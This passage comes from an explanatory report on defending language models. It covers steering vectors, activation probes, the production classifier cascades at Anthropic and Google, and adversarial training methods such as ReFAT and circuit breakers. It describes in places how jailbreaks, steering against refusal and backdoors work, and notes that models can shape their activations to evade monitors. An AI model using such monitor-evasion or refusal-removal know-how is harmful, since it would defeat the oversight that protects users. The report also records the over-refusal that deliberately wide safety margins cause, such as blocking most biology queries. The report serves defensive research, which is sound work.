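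Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the developer wants the third number to be 0.6 while the overall length stays at 1. A plain rotation shrinks the first two numbers in proportion and gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). But suppose the model relies so heavily on the first number that changing it does 25 times as much damage as changing either of the others by the same amount. The damage from the rotation is 25 × 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.6², or about 0.75. The alternative (0.6, 0.53, 0.6) also brings the third number to 0.6, but it leaves the first number alone and does damage of only about 0.43. COAST starts from the rotation and moves in small steps towards the point that does the least damage.

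In practice, COAST improved only slightly on plain rotation. Average accuracy over six benchmarks differed by at most about a third of a point between the two methods, and rotation scored higher in two of the four models. COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%.

The method also does not repair safeguards as it stands. The experiments steered models towards answering harmful requests and counted each harmful answer as a success, so they show that the method preserves arithmetic and general knowledge while steering switches off refusal. Weights taken from ordinary text may even penalise changes to refusal only lightly, because ordinary text seldom calls for it. In principle, a developer could set the weights to penalise changes along refusal directions heavily, but the experiments did not try this.

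Two other repairs add safety while the vector is being made. In one, Xiong and colleagues mixed harmful requests into the harmless examples used to make their compliance vector. In a preliminary test, the new vector kept its usefulness and left the model more robust to both direct harmful requests and jailbreaks than the original vector did.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (August 2026) optimises a steering vector to keep its intended effect on the text without making refusal less likely on harmful requests or more likely on harmless ones. The method tracks refusal through the probabilities of words typical of refusals, and leaves other words free to change because steering is meant to change them. This suits the evidence that refusal is often decided in the opening words. It may be less suited to the answers that Korznikov's team saw, in which a model began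 with a disclaimer and then complied.

Even with these repairs, developers still need to test the steered model itself. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and running safety tests, including automated jailbreaks, with and without it. They also recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector or its strength changes. The jailbreaks are the easiest part to leave out, but in Goyal and Daumé's experiments they were the only test that reliably exposed the damage.

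## Monitoring activations for harm and tampering

Tests before release cover only the attacks the testers thought of, so developers also monitor their models in use. One way that takes little extra compute is to read the activations a model already produces. A probe scores each request or answer for harm. If the score is high enough, the developer's system blocks the answer, switches to a weaker model or runs a more careful classifier. A detector can also trigger refusal steering, as in Luo and colleagues' method.

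### From activations to an alarm

The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the activation:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that raises or lowers every score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimated probability of harm.

Suppose w = (0.5, 0, 1) and b = −4. An activation of (2, 7, 5) gives a raw score of 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.88. An activation of (2, 7, 1) gives a raw score of −2, which becomes 0.12.

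To train the probe, a developer runs the model on requests that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and records the activations. A training algorithm then adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's average penalty, without changing the model's own weights. The penalty is −log(score) for a harmful request and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one. A harmful request that scores 0.88 gets a penalty of about 0.13, and one that scores 0.12 gets about 2.1.

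The probe scores the model's activation at every token, so the developer has to pool many scores into one decision. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains ten harmful tokens in a row with raw scores of 6, and every other token scores −2. The average is −1.92, so the document looks harmless. The maximum is 6, which catches the harm, but one odd token in a harmless document could also score 6.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the harmful passage still scores 6, while a single odd token among nine ordinary ones raises its window's average only to −1.2. Other probes learn which tokens to weight most, or keep a running average while the model writes.

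### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

The developer also chooses a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

Imagine a service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 10,094 alarms, and more than 99% of them are false. These are the results at three thresholds, with invented figures:

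| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 of 100 | 49,995 (5%) | 0.2% |
| Medium | 95 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 0.9% |
| High | 70 of 100 | 500 (0.05%) | 12% |

The last column comes from a general formula:

share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In this formula, p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the probe catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is one in 10,000 and f is one in 100, false alarms outnumber correct detections by about 100 to 1, even if the probe catches every harmful request.

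False alarms also build up when a monitor checks repeatedly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false alarm rate per check. A 5% rate per check becomes a 40% chance over ten checks. The rate per check alone therefore greatly understates how often the monitor would interrupt a long task.

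Many papers report neither rate and instead give AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao tested probes on an agent, a model that uses software tools, after it had read a tool's output containing a planted malicious instruction. The probes had to predict whether the agent would follow the instruction in any of ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. For two other probes, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 19% and 20%.

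That test had slightly fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had required in advance, and the agent was a small 7-billion-parameter model. Probes did better on two other datasets, catching 64% and 72% of the target cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. Under Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. A 1% limit requires 299 examples, and a 0.05% limit requires nearly 6,000.

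### Cascades and Anthropic's production system

A cascade screens every request with a low-compute classifier and sends only the flagged requests to a model that uses more compute. In the hypothetical service above, the low threshold flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the second model is a language model that correctly flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 94 harmful requests and blocks about 500 harmless ones. The language model processes only 5% of the traffic.

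The single probe at the medium threshold caught about as many harmful requests but raised 20 times as many false alarms. This arithmetic assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The gain shrinks if the probe and the language model tend to misclassify the same requests. The second stage also can't catch a harmful request that the probe missed.

Anthropic uses a cascade of this kind. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, were separate language models trained to enforce a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. They also processed requests and answers separately, so a harmful answer in coded language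 could be classified as harmless without the request as context.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with its request, which made the system harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a linear probe that runs before this classifier. The probe scores activations from every layer of the protected model as the model writes.

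A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Scoring an unfinished answer creates a problem in training. The labels cover whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, although nothing in the opening is harmful. The team therefore gave each position t in a conversation its own weight in the training penalty:

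weight at t = e^(z_t/τ) / (sum of the same quantity over all positions)

Here z_t is the raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose a harmful conversation has smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3 at three points. The first two each get about 0.25% of the weight and the last gets 99.5%, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. If a harmless conversation had the same scores, nearly all the weight would fall on the incorrect score of 3, so training would penalise the probe mainly for that error. A live monitor needs this penalty because a single false alarm interrupts the answer.

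The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It almost matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two worked better together than either did alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers.

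In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

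| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost figures are the most persuasive part of this table. Anthropic says the whole system would add roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

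The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found only one serious jailbreak, defined as one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate for the cascade of two language models would have produced one or two in as many attempts, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. Even the previous generation's rate would have produced only about four.

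No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme had found such methods against the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard for a monitor to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming. The probes examine only the user's input and read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

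The team trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on different material, including harmful requests buried in nearly a million tokens of computer code. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier:

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
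| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Same type of probe, using maximum scores | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Probe using short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging scores failed almost completely on long prompts, for the reason shown in the 1,000-token example. Taking the maximum score caught every long attack but flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts. The window-based probe avoided both failures without training on long prompts. Including long prompts in training also worked but required 22 times the training resources.

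No probe was best on every kind of data. The window-based probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. With this weighting, the probe's overall error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

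Google's cascade uses two thresholds: it accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. One cascade achieved a lower error than Flash alone while running Flash on fewer than a tenth of the prompts. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

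This research informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. Their detection figures, like those for Anthropic's system, come from test sets. In live traffic, a developer can count how often its monitor raises an alarm, but not how many harmful requests it misses.

### How deployed monitors have changed since

Anthropic extended its probes to cybersecurity later in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it used them to monitor three categories of use, ranging from clearly malicious work, such as writing computer worms, to work that is usually legitimate. Anthropic did not use the probes' alarms to block anything, because only vetted partners had access to the model.

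By September, the public model Claude Fable 5.1 had a full cascade. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a language model. The language model's output and the probe's score together determine whether a request is flagged. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the classifiers caught every harmful example. They also fired so consistently on tests of cyber skill that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

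This coverage also blocks some requests from legitimate users. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Better training examples can reduce false alarms without letting through as much harm as raising the classifier's threshold would.

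Developers may also want to catch harmful behaviour that no user asked for. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) tested probes for detecting sabotage and deception by the model. It reports that they outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost, and did not need access to the model's written reasoning. The paper recommends such probes for any risky deployment, though it warns that false alarms may be a problem in practice. A probe's accuracy also depends on the model's beliefs. If a model wrongly represents a destructive command as harmless, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to detect.

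### When monitors fail

A probe can also stop working properly after a model update. Suppose an update raises the raw score of every request by 0.5. Harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, so the AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless requests now cross the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in released model updates. Checks on ranking missed most of the damaging updates, but measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. Resetting the threshold using such prompts brought the rate back to its target. Live traffic is a poor substitute because it contains an unknown share of harmful requests and attackers can contribute to it.

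Steering should cause the same problem. If a probe reads activations at the layer where a developer adds a vector v, every raw score changes by w·v. The vector for JSON in the previous section's toy model was (4, 0, −3). With the probe weights used here, it lowers every raw score by 1, so a harmful request that scored 0.88 would score 0.73, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would miss it. A developer who steers a model therefore needs to recalibrate the monitors as well as repeat the jailbreak tests.

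Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, cite research showing that models can learn to shape their activations so that monitors miss harm.

Developers use several layers of defence partly because no monitor is secure against deliberate evasion. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations, and that a probe and a separate classifier compensate for each other's mistakes. Its red-teaming supports this for attackers who can only send text, but is weaker evidence about a model that has itself changed through training. Even text can change the relevant activations, since some of the jailbreaks covered earlier lowered a model's internal signal of harm.

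Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they cite an argument that preventing such attacks may be impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures aimed at the user as well as the individual request. Anthropic likewise combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training and later review of activity.

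As Gao points out, a model computes its activations from the text it receives, so an ideal classifier with the same text and unlimited computing power could do at least as well as a probe. Anthropic found that its probe catches things its separate classifier misses, which is compatible with Gao's point because real classifiers are far from ideal. In practice, the advantage of a probe is that it extracts useful information with little computation.

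### Can a model detect steering?

The monitors described so far are meant to detect harm. Detecting tampering with activations is a different task, because someone can steer a model even when the prompt is harmless. In a preprint first posted in November 2025, Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to report such tampering themselves.

They fine-tuned seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In half of the detection examples, they added a vector for a concept, such as London, to the activations about two thirds of the way through the network, and the model had to say that a concept had been injected and name it. In another quarter, they did the same but used a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. In the rest, they added either a random vector or nothing, and the model had to report that no concept had been injected.

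The researchers then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. Before fine-tuning, none of the models detected more than about 8% of the vectors. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, while Llama 3 8B detected only 43%.

The standard test included only 125 trials without an edit, and none of the models reported one in those trials. A model that raises false alarms 1% of the time would still pass this test more than a quarter of the time, and a 1% rate would be far too high for a service where tampering is rare. In a separate test that varied which token the researchers edited, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms 4–6% of the time.

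Stronger edits were easier to detect. Gemma noticed almost none at half the vector's natural strength, 56% at full strength and 94% at double strength. The researchers had predicted a sharp rise from this formula:

signal = a√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here a is the steering strength, v is the vector, and Σ describes how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. If activations normally vary by about 2 units along v, an edit of 1 unit is hard to distinguish from that variation, while an edit of 6 units is easy to detect.

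The models learned to detect only some kinds of tampering. Gemma usually detected vectors of the same length made in other ways if they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, but it detected between 0% and 9% of those that pointed elsewhere. A report of no tampering therefore gives little assurance that a model hasn't been edited in ways unlike those in its training.

Detecting an edit also did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and this succeeded more often in all five after detection training. In Gemma, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained models, because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, which did not count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer.

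Detection training weakened Qwen2.5-32B's safeguards. When the researchers steered the model towards complying with harmful requests, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. Without steering, it complied with 23% of the requests, up from 1%.

The learned changes also damaged Gemma's general ability. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 51% on a broad knowledge test and from 83% to 13% on school mathematics. Scaling the changes back by a tenth kept detection intact and recovered part of the loss, but mathematics accuracy rose only to 33%.

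Fonseca Rivera and Africa think that detecting steering did not help the model resist it because detection and resistance depend on different computations. In Gemma, the later layers gradually turned many steering vectors towards one shared direction, which the model used to report an edit. The training did not teach it to use that signal to cancel the edit. A model would probably need to be trained to answer correctly while its activations are being altered, which is closer to the adversarial training in the next section.

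A separate probe looks like a better starting point for a developer who wants to catch tampering in its own service. The researchers' own theory suggests that a simple linear readout can detect a known steering vector, and adding a probe doesn't change the model's weights.

The findings matter more immediately for safety audits. When Anthropic suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, it assumes that the model will not notice the edit and react to it. Earlier research by Jack Lindsey found that production Claude models could detect injected vectors without special training, though unreliably. Auditors should therefore check whether a model can detect their edits before treating its steered behaviour as natural.

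### Where monitoring stops working

A monitor protects a model only where someone chooses to run the monitor. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's system card. The general public gets Fable, which has strict classifiers, and vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser ones, so Fable's extra protection comes entirely from the software around the model.

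Monitoring activations with a probe works as long as the developer keeps the weights private and every request passes through its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it with their own software and can leave the probe out. Training the model to report when it is being steered wouldn't help much either, because the report would go to the person doing the steering.

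## Training models to withstand altered activations

Some researchers try to build protection into the weights, so that it stays with the model wherever it runs. They disturb the model's activations during training and teach it to refuse harmful requests anyway.

Training a model to withstand altered activations is a form of adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model while training it and corrects the mistakes that result. Image recognition researchers have used adversarial training for over a decade. The main versions that work on a language model's internal vectors appeared between March and September 2024. They stop many text jailbreaks, but later tests found them much less effective against someone who can edit the model.

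### Why attack vectors instead of text

Attacking a model with text is slow because text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker has to improve a prompt by trying many substitutions and keeping the ones that help. R2D2, a method Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for adversarial suffixes this way throughout training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated that each of these attacks takes 2,570 passes through the model, even with the shortcuts R2D2 uses.

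An attacker can change a vector by any amount. One backward pass gives the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the vector would make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker adjusts all the numbers slightly at once, then repeats the process. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten rounds, or 20 passes in all.

The other reason is that training against altered activations might protect a model from prompts that nobody has written yet. Developers can train only against the text attacks they know about, and a model may learn to resist only those. But every jailbreak has to work through the model's activations, and Ball and colleagues later found that very different prompts can have similar effects there. The training also includes some altered activations that no text could produce, which are harder cases than the model will get from people who can only send it prompts.

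### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training sets two optimisers against each other:

minimise over θ: average of [ largest L(h + δ, θ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ] + β·U(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, h is the activation for a harmful request, and δ is the perturbation, of length at most ε, that the adversary adds to h. L is the penalty for failing to refuse. The adversary looks for the δ that makes L largest, and the developer looks for weights that keep L small even in that worst case, so researchers call this a min-max objective. U is a penalty for poor answers to harmless requests, and β sets how much it counts.

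Consider a toy model whose activations have two numbers, both of which are signs of harm. A harmful request gives (1, 1) and a harmless one gives (−1, −1). The model has learned to use only the first number. Its refusal score is 3 times that number, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of refusing. It refuses the harmful request 95% of the time. With ε set to 1.2, one training step goes like this:

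1. The adversary looks for the most damaging perturbation. Only the first number matters to the model, so the adversary spends everything on it and chooses (−1.2, 0).
2. The model runs on the altered activation, (−0.2, 1). Its score falls from 3 to −0.6, and its chance of refusing falls to 35%.
3. The training algorithm computes the penalty, −log(0.35), which is about 1.04. Without the perturbation it would have been 0.05.
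4. The algorithm changes the weights to reduce that penalty. The second number is still a clear sign of harm, so most of the change goes there. With a step size of 1, the weights go from (3, 0) to about (2.87, 0.65).

The adversary then starts again on the new model, and its best perturbation leaves a 50% chance of refusal, up from 35%. If training eventually brings both weights to 3, the chance rises to 71%, because the adversary has to split its perturbation between two numbers.

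The model could also reduce the penalty by adding 4 to every score, which would raise the attacked request's score from −0.6 to 3.4. But this would also raise the harmless request's score from −3 to 1, so the model would usually refuse that request too. The usefulness term U is meant to discourage this.

The bound ε matters because a perturbation of length 2.83 would turn (1, 1) into (−1, −1). No rule based only on the activation could then distinguish the request to refuse from the one to answer.

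### Continuous adversarial training in embedding space

Xhonneux and colleagues apply the perturbation to the embeddings, the vectors into which the model turns the tokens of the prompt. They limit its length to a fraction of the average length of an embedding. Their method, continuous adversarial training, has a penalty with three parts:

penalty = −log p(safe answer | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | harmless request)

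The first part pushes the model towards a refusal, always "Sorry, I can't do that", while the harmful request x is under attack. The second part pushes the model away from the particular harmful answer that the adversary is trying to get. The last part preserves usefulness, and training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. In early experiments, the push away from harmful answers tended to dominate and the model stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers capped that push.

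The tests covered five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and used two text-based attacks, a type the models had not been trained against. One attack searched for adversarial suffixes, and the other used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10.

| Model | Suffix attack success | Rewriting attack success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
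|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Protection against disturbed embeddings clearly also works against suffixes. It works much less consistently against rewritten requests, and on Phi-3-Mini it doesn't work against them at all. These figures come from 40 harmful requests, so the outcome of a single request changes them by 2.5 percentage points.

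A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary examples and compares the model's answers with those of its original version, which discourages the model from changing too much. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO reduced the success rate of both attacks to zero, and the model still answered 90% of harmless requests.

CAPO and the basic method take far less compute than R2D2, which needed about 166 million passes for its whole training run. CAPO needed about 553,000 and the basic method 234,000, roughly 700 times fewer than R2D2. The added robustness seems to come from the perturbations. CAPO training on Gemma lowered the success rate of suffixes by only 2.5 points without any attack, but by 62.5 points with a single round of attack instead of ten.

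*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why training on disturbed embeddings helps against text attacks, even though the two kinds of attack look so different. The explanation is based on a much simplified attention model with an embedding step, and the paper proposes an extra training term that follows from it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training on adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length, which would help explain why training on short attacks works well.

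Two years on, researchers treat the embedding-space method as the standard starting point for low-compute adversarial training, and later methods mostly build on it. MixAT, from 2025, adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks at a similar running time. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the compute further.

### Latent adversarial training

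The adversary can also perturb the residual stream at one or more layers, where the model represents concepts more abstractly than in the embeddings. This is called latent adversarial training. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn discussed the idea in online posts starting in 2019, and others tried it on image models.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) sought to protect models against failures the developer has no examples of. Their adversary was designed to make the model do worse at its task, rather than to produce any particular bad answer. To get failures they could measure, they planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), then trained on clean data to see whether the backdoors would fade.

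On an image classifier, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unseen kinds of attack by 68% more than perturbing the input did. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. On Llama 2 7B, latent training was better at removing backdoors with one dataset, while embedding-space training was better with another. Some runs of both methods made the backdoors harder to remove. Casper and colleagues add that latent training is less predictable than the embedding version, needs more configuration, and is sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test jailbreaks.

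In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a target. It perturbs the activations for the prompt to make the model produce a specific harmful answer, while the model learns to refuse. They found that perturbing several layers at once, each with its own limit, usually worked better than perturbing one. Their strongest version combines these perturbations with embedding-space attacks.

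| Attack on Llama-3 8B | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer opened by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement in this table. Adversarial training removed most of the remaining vulnerability and prevented the increase in vulnerability to rewritten requests. It needed 9 times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed more than 6,500 times as many. The difference in computing time between adversarial training and R2D2 was smaller, about 36-fold, because passes can run in parallel. The researchers could still find successful attack prompts by hand.

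The same approach also removed backdoors without requiring the developer to know the trigger, and it made "unlearned" knowledge harder to restore. In both cases, ordinary fine-tuning tends to hide a behaviour instead of removing it.

### Training without the refusal direction

A gradient-based adversary uses most of its computation to find a perturbation that researchers may already know. If many jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, a developer can remove that direction during training and skip the search.

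Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first checked that this shortcut makes sense. They took successful jailbreaks of four kinds and reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working. They also compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of equal length, measuring how much each one raised the likelihood of a harmful answer relative to a refusal. The refusal direction from the last few layers had nearly the largest effect.

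Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse with the direction missing:

penalty = −p·log P(refusal | H − R) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | H) − log P(good answer | harmless request)

H denotes the activations for a harmful request, and R denotes the refusal direction at each layer. The training step removes R from H with probability p and otherwise leaves H unchanged. R shifts as the weights change, so the algorithm recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with its activations unaltered.

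These are the attack success rates for Llama-3 8B after different kinds of training. The passes are per training step, forward and then backward:

| Training | Passes | Suffix search | Rewriting | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27% | 30% | 53% |
| Refusal training | 1 / 1 | 28% | 29% | 51% |
| Text attacks (R2D2) | 2,566 / 6 | 23% | 19% | 44% |
| Embedding attacks | 11 / 11 | 12% | 16% | 37% |
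| Latent attacks | 11 / 11 | 9% | 21% | 45% |
| Direction removed (ReFAT) | 1.5 / 1 | 13% | 12% | 10% |

ReFAT defends against text attacks about as well as the embedding and latent methods, with a tenth of the compute. It stands out against removal of the refusal direction (the last column), which is also the attack used in its training. That attack succeeded 93% of the time on the Gemma model and 86% on the Mistral model before training, and 19% and 21% of the time after it.

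When edited, the original Llama model opened in a friendly tone and went on to give a harmful answer. The ReFAT version often opened in the same tone but then refused, so the edit still changed how the answer began but no longer determined how it continued.

Some suffixes still worked, and Yu and colleagues noticed that these tended to make the model switch to another language or to slang. They had computed the direction from requests in standard English, and the refusal direction varies between languages, so these failures may be due to the direction as much as to the training.

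### Circuit breakers

All these methods teach a model to keep refusing, but if the refusal fails, nothing prevents the model from writing the harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with that case in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Two of them had also led the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*.

Circuit breakers target the processing that produces harmful text and leave the decision to refuse roughly as it was. The developer collects examples of such text and trains the model so that its activations on them no longer resemble the original ones. When the model starts a harmful answer, this training diverts its internal state, and the output is usually incoherent or a refusal. The training involves no adversary. The idea is that a harmful answer needs much the same internal states whichever attack led to it, so the developer has to cover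 the kinds of harmful answer rather than the kinds of attack.

The training uses two penalties. The rerouting penalty applies to harmful text:

L_s = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

Here h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the activation of the model in training. If h_old is (3, 4) and h_new is (4, 3), the cosine similarity and the penalty are both 0.96. If h_new is instead (4, −3), it is at a right angle to h_old and the penalty is zero. Because the penalty is the maximum of the cosine similarity and zero, turning h_new further, toward the opposite direction from h_old, doesn't reduce it.

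The retain penalty applies to text on which the model should stay the same:

L_r = ‖h_old − h_new‖

This is the distance between the two activations. The total penalty is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with the two penalties weighted equally.

When a well-trained chat model reads a harmful request, its activations lead it to refuse, so rerouting them would damage the refusals. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many of the harmful examples and kept only the answers. They also added ordinary refusals to the examples on which training should preserve the model's activations.

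| Attack success | Mistral 7B | Mistral, text attacks (R2D2) | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 58% | 17% | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| Suffix search | 89% | 8% | 11% | 45% | 3% |
| Rewriting by another model | 70% | 60% | 23% | 19% | 8% |
| Steering against refusal | 74% | 31% | 6% | 91% | 9% |
| Average of ten tests | 77% | 32% | 10% | 38% | 4% |

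R2D2 was slightly better than circuit breakers against suffixes, which it had been trained on, but far worse against rewritten requests. Circuit breakers did well against all the attacks and changed scores on general benchmarks by less than 1%. They also reduced harmful answers prompted by doctored images and harmful actions by tool-using models by more than 80% each.

The training data still has to cover a range of harmful answers. When the researchers trained on one category of harm and tested on others, protection depended on how similar the categories were. Training on cybercrime alone generalised less well than training on illegal activities as a whole. The researchers also limit their claims to single exchanges, not long conversations.

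### What the training costs in usefulness

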